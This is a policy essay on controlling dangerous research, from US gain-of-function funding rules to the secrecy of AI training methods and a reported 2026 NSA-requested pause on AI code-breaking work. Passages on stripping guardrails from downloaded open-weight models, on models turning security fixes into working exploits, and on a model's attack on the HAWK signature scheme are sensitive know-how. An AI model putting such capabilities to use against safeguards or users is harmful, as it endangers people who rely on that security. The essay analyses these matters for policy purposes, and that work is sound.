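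Within that limit, funding conditions have several advantages over secrecy. A researcher who takes a grant agrees to its terms, so the government need not win an argument about prior restraint. Officials can also refuse to fund an experiment without proving to a judge that it would cause a disaster, and if nobody does the experiment, there is no result to leak. The work that officials fund can remain open, which fits Directive 189's preference for unrestricted research. The 2013 framework required that scientists expect to share their results broadly, though by 2017 this had become a requirement to communicate them "responsibly".

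However, reviewing research before it starts requires someone to predict the result. Some scientists objected that if they knew what a virus would do, they would not need the experiment. Epstein answers that reviewers have to rely on reasonable expectations, because they must decide whether a project should begin before its results are known.

It also relies on researchers and funders to notice which projects need review. Under the 2017 framework the health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein thinks that either these respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research escaped review, and finds neither explanation reassuring.

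The coronavirus research that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much can depend on the definition. NIH decided that the project fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework. But the grant required the laboratory to stop and notify NIH if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, argued angrily about whether this was "gain-of-function" research. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that the rules required officials to review.

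### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered a replacement. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement was in place. It defines such research as work that could have serious consequences for society and that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment.

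The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether. It drops the old lists and covers any biological agent. Borderline projects go through these steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal might meet the definition.
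2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits, and write a plan to prevent the dangerous result.
3. A single review body for the whole government examines the proposal, if possible within 90 days.
4. The agency decides whether to fund it, with the plan as a condition of the grant.
5. If the work later seems to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

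The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who lie to obtain federal money.

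The policy does little about publication itself. It says that journals "should consider" a special review for such papers. But a grant's safety plan can include limits on sharing information, and the policy tells institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. It does not specify who decides which information would do so.

Scientists have criticised the policy's breadth. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks it is so uncertain that it could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall says it will discourage all research on infectious disease. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article from 虎嗅网, reports both comments and adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function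 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

Private research is still mostly outside the government's control. Trump's order called for a strategy on it, and a proposal to fill any gaps in the law, within 180 days. The July 2026 policy came out almost nine months after that deadline. It says only that a working group will explore the options, and it states that stopping all such research would take a new statute. A laboratory with no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules, and one that does not may find it harder to get federal grants and contracts later.

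### Whether funding conditions could reach private AI research

Funding conditions could cover much of the AI research at universities. The July policy already requires institutions with federal life science grants to look for dangerous biology research funded from other sources and to report it every year. If agencies set similar terms for AI, a university might have to review a project on cheaper training methods even if a private foundation had funded it. The university would have a strong reason to comply, because a violation by one laboratory could put the grants of many others at risk.

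The leading AI companies are much harder to influence this way, since investors and customers fund their research and losing access to research grants would hardly affect them. Losing federal contracts would matter more, but a company could decide that its freedom to publish was worth more than its sales to the government. Neither loss could affect a start-up that had no grants or contracts.

The First Amendment also limits the conditions that the government can attach to its funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive federal funds to fight AIDS. The justices distinguished between conditions on what a programme pays for and conditions that control what recipients say outside it. An agency could therefore probably restrict publication of methods that it had paid a company to develop. Its legal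 case would be much weaker if it used one small contract to stop the company from publishing any of its own research.

Review before the work starts may also suit AI methods badly. Reviewers can easily see the danger in a proposal to make a flu virus spread through the air, but a proposal to make AI training cheaper sounds harmless. The National Security Agency's reviewers had the same trouble with the grant that led to RSA. A large training run is easier to review, because a company has to plan it and secure the chips in advance. Officials could attach a stopping rule like the one in the Wuhan grant, requiring the developer to pause and report if the model passed a test of, for example, its ability to break into computer networks. The rule would control whether that particular model could be developed further, but the method could still be published.

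The biology policy also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign institution or person that the government considers a concern. Scientists may use software to design a new pathogen, and the ban applies when they propose to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning such work. The exemption makes sense in biology because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. An AI model, however, is itself a computer file, so an AI rule with the same exemption would cover almost nothing.

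Congress has regulated private laboratories directly in one part of biology. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections, regardless of who pays for the work. A similar law for AI could apply to anyone who operates a large enough cluster of chips, including companies that take no federal money. It would regulate what they do with the chips but leave them free to publish their methods.

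## How long AI companies have kept their methods secret

AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret to stay ahead of rivals, although no law requires it. How long these secrets have lasted is some of the best evidence on whether classification could work.

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic showed METR's staff confidential evidence, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

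In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as conceding that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic's chief science officer answered with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. These figures show how good the models became, but not how the companies trained them.

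### GPT-2 and its replications

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but released the weights of only a small version, for fear that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

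OpenAI had published a paper on the method, so anyone with enough data and computing power could try to make a copy. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made one with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They put their weights online to show that partial secrecy was futile. OpenAI released its largest version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

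Other researchers also chose to publish. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that people could study the threat. The team published the code at once and the weights of the largest model some months later. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he wrote that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish.

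GPT-2 is weak evidence about secret methods, because OpenAI had published the method. Withholding the weights protected the model for about six months, because training a copy was cheap. Two students could not afford to copy one of today's leading models, even if they knew exactly how its developers had made it.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model that reasoned at length before answering. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. But it did not publish the procedure, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

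The method was worth hiding. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as the earlier GPT-4o but scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The gain therefore seems to have come mostly from training after pretraining.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. It published both the weights and a description of the method. DeepSeek reported these scores, with a December 2024 version of o1 for comparison:

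| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had solved only about 12 per cent of the AIME problems. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

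DeepSeek's researchers first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by giving an ordinary language model problems whose answers software could check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, points out that the researchers did not need people to write out examples of good reasoning.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and the software scores them. The software then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose four of sixteen answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive numbers more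 likely and answers with negative numbers less likely.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues describe how they fixed this:

1. They trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
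3. They had the model write many answers, kept the best, added other kinds of material and trained it on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples.
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, on all kinds of tasks, and also rewarded answers that people would probably prefer.

### Whether DeepSeek copied the method

DeepSeek probably found the core of o1's method on its own. Its researchers had published the group-scoring technique in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. They released a preview of R1 that November, ten weeks after o1-preview, which suggests they were already working on something similar. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a reasoning model with a similar training method on the same day that DeepSeek released the full R1. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind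 o1.

OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote that they had not done this deliberately, but that web pages in their training data contained text from OpenAI's models. Such text could have improved R1, but it could hardly have revealed how OpenAI trained o1, especially since users never saw o1's full reasoning.

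OpenAI's announcement may have helped competitors more than any copying did. Once they knew that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, they could commit chips and staff to it with much less risk of wasting them. Fouchier's early announcement about bird flu helped other laboratories in the same way. A government that classified a training method but let the company sell the finished model would still give competitors this help every time.

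American classification would have changed little in this case. OpenAI was already keeping its method secret, and American law could not have stopped a company in Hangzhou from publishing its own method.

Some AI secrets may last longer than four months. People know about o1's method because someone else published a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic may have other methods that nobody outside the companies has found in years, and these would be missing from any history of AI secrets.

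### Leaks, staff movement and theft

Some company secrets are stolen or leaked rather than rediscovered. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

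Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. They are not allowed to take documents, but they remember which experiments worked. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. In June 2025, Meta hired Trapit Bansal, whom OpenAI had credited as a foundational contributor to its o1 model.

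No public evidence shows that any of these events gave a rival a complete training method. But successful spies avoid notice, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

Classification would do more to stop staff from passing on methods than to stop independent discovery. The government could vet staff before they saw a sensitive method and prosecute those who passed it on, and a researcher could not discuss the method with a new employer whose staff had no clearance. Companies can already sue over stolen trade secrets, and prosecutors can charge the thieves, but neither can act against a competitor who finds the same method independently. A classification law could allow the government to do so, but only within the United States.

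### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how fast valuable methods spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each leading open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. For R1, that closed model was o1-preview, which came out 130 days earlier. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index.

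Two other estimates cover only cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. One is from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and the other is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight models behind by |
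|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |
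| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

There is no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap, previously between six and ten months, had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

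The higher figures may be nearer the truth. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, and the gap on private ones was about twice as large. All these estimates also use closed models that the public can buy, and companies have better ones in-house. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its index, and another internal model had reached 186.3 by November. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model in early December, scored 179.4.

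The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is also only a rough measure of how long methods stay secret. The makers of an open-weight model might catch up by using a different method, training on a closed model's outputs, or using more chips. Still, if they repeatedly match closed models released a few months earlier, they must have found either the secret methods or others about as good.

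### Why methods matter when chips are scarce

Chips are a weaker barrier than uranium or plutonium because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. The Commerce Department's abandoned export rule also set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

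机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This makes publication especially valuable to outsiders. A company may run thousands of experiments to find one method that works, and someone who reads the paper learns the method without running the failed experiments.

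Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast methods improve. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is the model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, k is how much capability rises with more computing power, and b is the quality of the method.

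The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family differed in size but shared the same data and algorithms, so differences in their capability should have come from computing power alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k and taking the exponential gives roughly 6, so each year developers needed about one sixth as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. A training run that cost $60 million one year would cost about $10 million the next.

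This figure is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods, whether or not they were the most capable, they found a yearly gain of about 9 times. They also had to assume that a better method saves the same share of computing power in small and large runs.

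Their calculation counts training data as part of a "method". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model design by training small models with the public recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these estimates are right, classifying papers on algorithms would miss much of the progress unless the law also covered how companies collect and filter data.

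### What a secret is worth in months

Suppose a company finds a method that halves the cost of training, and keeps it secret. Everyone else improves sixfold a year without it. After *t* years they need only 1/6<sup>*t*</sup> of the computing power they need today, so they have made up for the missing method when 6<sup>*t*</sup> = 2. This gives

*t* = log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.39 years

or about 4.6 months. A rogue actor with a fixed budget would therefore reach any given capability about 4.6 months later than if the company had published.

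The answer depends on the size of the saving and on how fast others improve:

| Yearly improvement by others | Secret saves a third | Secret saves half | Secret saves nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.4 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.7 months | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 9 times | 2.2 months | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 50 times | 1.2 months | 2.1 months | 7 months |

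Patel and Han's results suggest a longer delay. If their two gains multiply, public methods and data together became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or just under twice as efficient each year. At that rate, halving training costs would equal about 13 months of public progress. But they tested only small training runs and left out reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has been.

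The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- Nobody else finds, steals or publishes the method. If a competitor publishes it after two months, the secret can't delay anyone by more than two months.
- A rogue actor benefits from everyone else's progress. In practice most of the best methods are inside companies, so someone who depends on published work may improve more slowly, and the secret would then be worth more.
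- Chips stay the same price. If they get cheaper, outsiders catch up sooner.
- The method only makes training cheaper. A method that gives models a new ability, as o1's arguably did, is worth more than its savings.
- The secrecy does not itself slow others down.

The last assumption is reasonable for one method but not for a large classification scheme. By this formula, five secret methods that each halved the cost of training would together give a delay of about 23 months. But they would also make training 32 times as efficient, which is nearly two years of progress for the whole field, and outsiders could hardly keep improving sixfold a year without any of them. The studies of patent secrecy orders by Gross and by De Rassenfosse and colleagues also suggest that secrecy reduces follow-on invention. If secrecy cut the pace from sixfold to threefold a year, each secret would give a longer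 delay, but useful research would slow down too.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

A delay of several months improves security only if publication would have helped attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether it would have.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. They then ask whether attackers could use it, which depends on whether the attackers would read and understand the paper and on how much else they would need. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

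For defenders, they ask the same questions, and also whether publication will bring more people to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

How much disclosure helps defenders varies a lot between fields. It tends to help them in software, where a maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

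Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than with publishing software flaws. They argue that AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Software that detects artificial content helps, but attackers can test their work against it and keep what it misses.

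The comparison with software flaws may also have become less reassuring since 2020, because publishing a fix can now help attackers before it protects anyone. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress. A paper could therefore fail their test and still be worth publishing. They also reject the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a research community deciding on its norms, but the US government cannot decide for the whole field. If a Chinese company is about to publish a similar method, an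 American ban delays attackers only until that company publishes.

### Downloading a model instead of reading a paper

A rogue actor may not need to know a company's training methods. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the results of its training without paying for it, and can then remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

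This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's framework well. They expect a publication's scientific ideas to help the most capable readers, its code to help less capable ones, and its weights to help those who cannot afford to train a model. For a method of training leading models, the Goldilocks zone contains mostly companies and states with many chips. Terrorists and criminals would usually benefit later, when one of those companies released the weights of a model trained with the method.

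Classifying a method would then protect the public mainly by delaying the next open-weight model. Restricting the release of weights would be more direct, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American law could not stop their developers from releasing them. By Raschka's measure, these models are about three months ahead of the best American one.

Open weights help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its head, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The critic seems right about hospitals, so the months before an open-weight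 model catches up give slow defenders valuable time to prepare.

The argument that rogue actors can just download a model is weakest for methods that improve an existing model. DeepSeek's researchers started from a finished base model and later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, which a criminal group could afford. A cheap method for making a downloaded model much better at breaking into hospital networks, for example, would put such a group in the Goldilocks zone. The case for keeping that method secret is much stronger than the case for hiding a method that makes a $60 million training run cheaper.

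## The 2026 pause on AI code-breaking research

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly stopped using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, at the National Security Agency's request. The agency was also considering lasting rules for such work, including security clearances for company researchers. This is the closest the United States has come to trying what Mark and Scher describe, although the findings were about ciphers rather than training methods. The companies also seem to have complied without a formal order.

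### The attack on HAWK

Four months before the public heard of any pause, Anthropic published the kind of research that the agency later wanted to control. It was an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most signature schemes now in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and the scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

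Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model called Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw. HAWK depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack on the scheme, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. Several copies of the model read the published papers, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy dropped the symmetry idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

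The process took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. The employee who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

For a small HAWK key size, the attack cut the expected work from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed much of the scheme's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

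The model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that protects much internet traffic. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it is far too slow to use and does not work on the full cipher. The model found it in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

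Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of both results to the US government and to other companies, and published everything on 28 July, including demonstration code. Publishing was easy to justify because nobody was using HAWK. The company also said researchers should consider what to do if a model broke a cipher that people relied on, and suggested that universities, government and industry work out the answer together. Over the following months, the government and a few companies dealt with that question in private.

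### What is on the record

On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had paused work that might lead to code-breaking advances. Two days later the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In the warning, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces, the agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

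The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the agency's own warning of "a significant threat". The agency's original wording described the discoveries and future quantum computers together, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the government and the companies coordinated their next statements to calm people.

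In a statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

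They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not name the affected ciphers or mention a pause or a government request to stop.

Sam Altman came closer to confirming a pause. On a podcast produced by Marc Andreessen's investment firm, he said encryption was a special case and the government had "correctly" claimed the right to choose who sees such work and when. He did not say OpenAI had stopped anything, but he clearly thought the government had taken charge.

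### What unnamed sources added

Most of the detail about the pauses comes from a Reuters report of 6 December, based on two anonymous sources and carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). On the same day Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). He reported that the discussions had been going on privately since the summer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

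| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Public statements by the NSA, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The companies consulted the government on what to disclose | Public statement by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The NSA asked the companies to pause | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; also VandeHei and The New York Times |
| Anthropic has been on hold since October | One unnamed source in Geo News |
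| Google almost stopped in November | Two unnamed sources in Geo News |
| OpenAI has paused too | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; also The Information |
| The government has rejected or pulled back several AI models | VandeHei, who names no source |

The accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. Reuters' sources said they had, while VandeHei found it unclear. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Reuters was the first to report Google's pause. Reports of the NSA's request are fairly credible because they come from several outlets, though those outlets may have shared some sources.

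It is also unclear how complete the pauses were. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. In their statement, the companies also mentioned Anthropic's "recent papers" on lattice cryptography, which they said were unrelated to the weaknesses. Either Anthropic finished that work before October, or its pause does not cover all cryptography.

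The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was protecting the companies from hostile foreign actors while advancing research that improves national security (quoted in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026). In that statement, the NSA did not deny asking for a pause. It could have asked three companies to stop one kind of research and still believed that it was not slowing down AI.

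### The rules under consideration

Reuters' sources in Geo News said that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. The agency was considering three measures:

- people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking finding made with AI;
- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers with commercial AI models.

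Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Companies often need cleared staff for secret government contracts, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. A clearance rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s.

The first look resembles the voluntary review of papers that the agency ran in the 1980s. The agency was ahead of outside researchers then, but it may not be now, since in 2026 the companies seem to have told it something it did not expect. It would therefore need a first look partly to learn, and its reviewers might take much longer to judge a result that was new to them.

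The other two rules would not work without limits on what customers may ask a model to do. If a model can find a weakness once, a customer with access to a similar model may be able to find it again, even if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. The HAWK attack needed one person without special expertise, 60 hours and a sum that a criminal group could raise.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But an honest tester and an attacker make the same request. Designers seem to be free to test new proposals such as HAWK, because the safeguards cover only "widely used" cryptography, but a bank that wants to check the cipher it already uses may be refused help. No one can enforce such limits on an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

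### Where the legal authority could come from

According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), it is unclear what legal authority the NSA has to impose restrictions. Ordinary classification rules do not seem to be enough, because the companies made these discoveries with their own models.

The companies could agree to let the NSA classify their research. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, whose rules let officials classify independent research if the researcher asks them to, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in the results. A company that put its cryptography team under a government contract would probably give the agency the power to classify the team's findings. Once they were classified, publishing them could be a crime even for an outsider under section 798, which covers classified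 information about codes and ciphers. Congress has not written such an offence for any other part of AI research.

A company that refused would be harder to control. In 1978 the Justice Department concluded that the government could not use arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas. A compulsory first look would raise the same problem if researchers had to wait for permission. Export controls could still stop a company from sending unpublished results to foreign colleagues, but the Commerce Department, not the NSA, administers those rules for commercial technology. The department has been cautious about AI and has already abandoned one rule on exporting model weights.

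The pause is harder to fit into the usual legal categories because it stops people from doing the work, whereas a prior restraint stops them from publishing it. In that respect the pause is closer to the Banned research in MIRI's draft treaty than to classification. A company told to stop running a model on certain problems might have a weaker free speech claim than a scientist told to withhold a finished paper, because nobody has yet written anything to suppress.

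The government may not need a legal power if companies are unwilling to refuse its requests. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway. A company that depends on officials' goodwill and is fighting their department in court has good reasons to grant a request it could lawfully refuse.

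### The argument for restriction

Officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. The NSA publicly expressed a similar concern, saying that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' models, research and people (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a hacker got into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023. A pause prevents the theft of discoveries that the companies would otherwise have made.

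This is a good reason for better security, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they have put in place, but a weaker reason to stop the research. If searching for weaknesses costs about as much as the HAWK attack did, a foreign government would gain more from stealing the model than from stealing any one finding. The model could still be stolen during a pause, because the companies would still have it.

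The stronger argument for the pause is that replacing ciphers takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else and employ some of the world's best engineers, yet they expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Hospitals, small banks and local governments will probably need much longer. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. Every month that nobody develops a practical attack gives these slower organisations more time to switch.

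The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Only a delay in the attack can protect messages that have already been recorded, because new ciphers cannot be applied to them retroactively. This protection is temporary, but many secrets lose their value with age.

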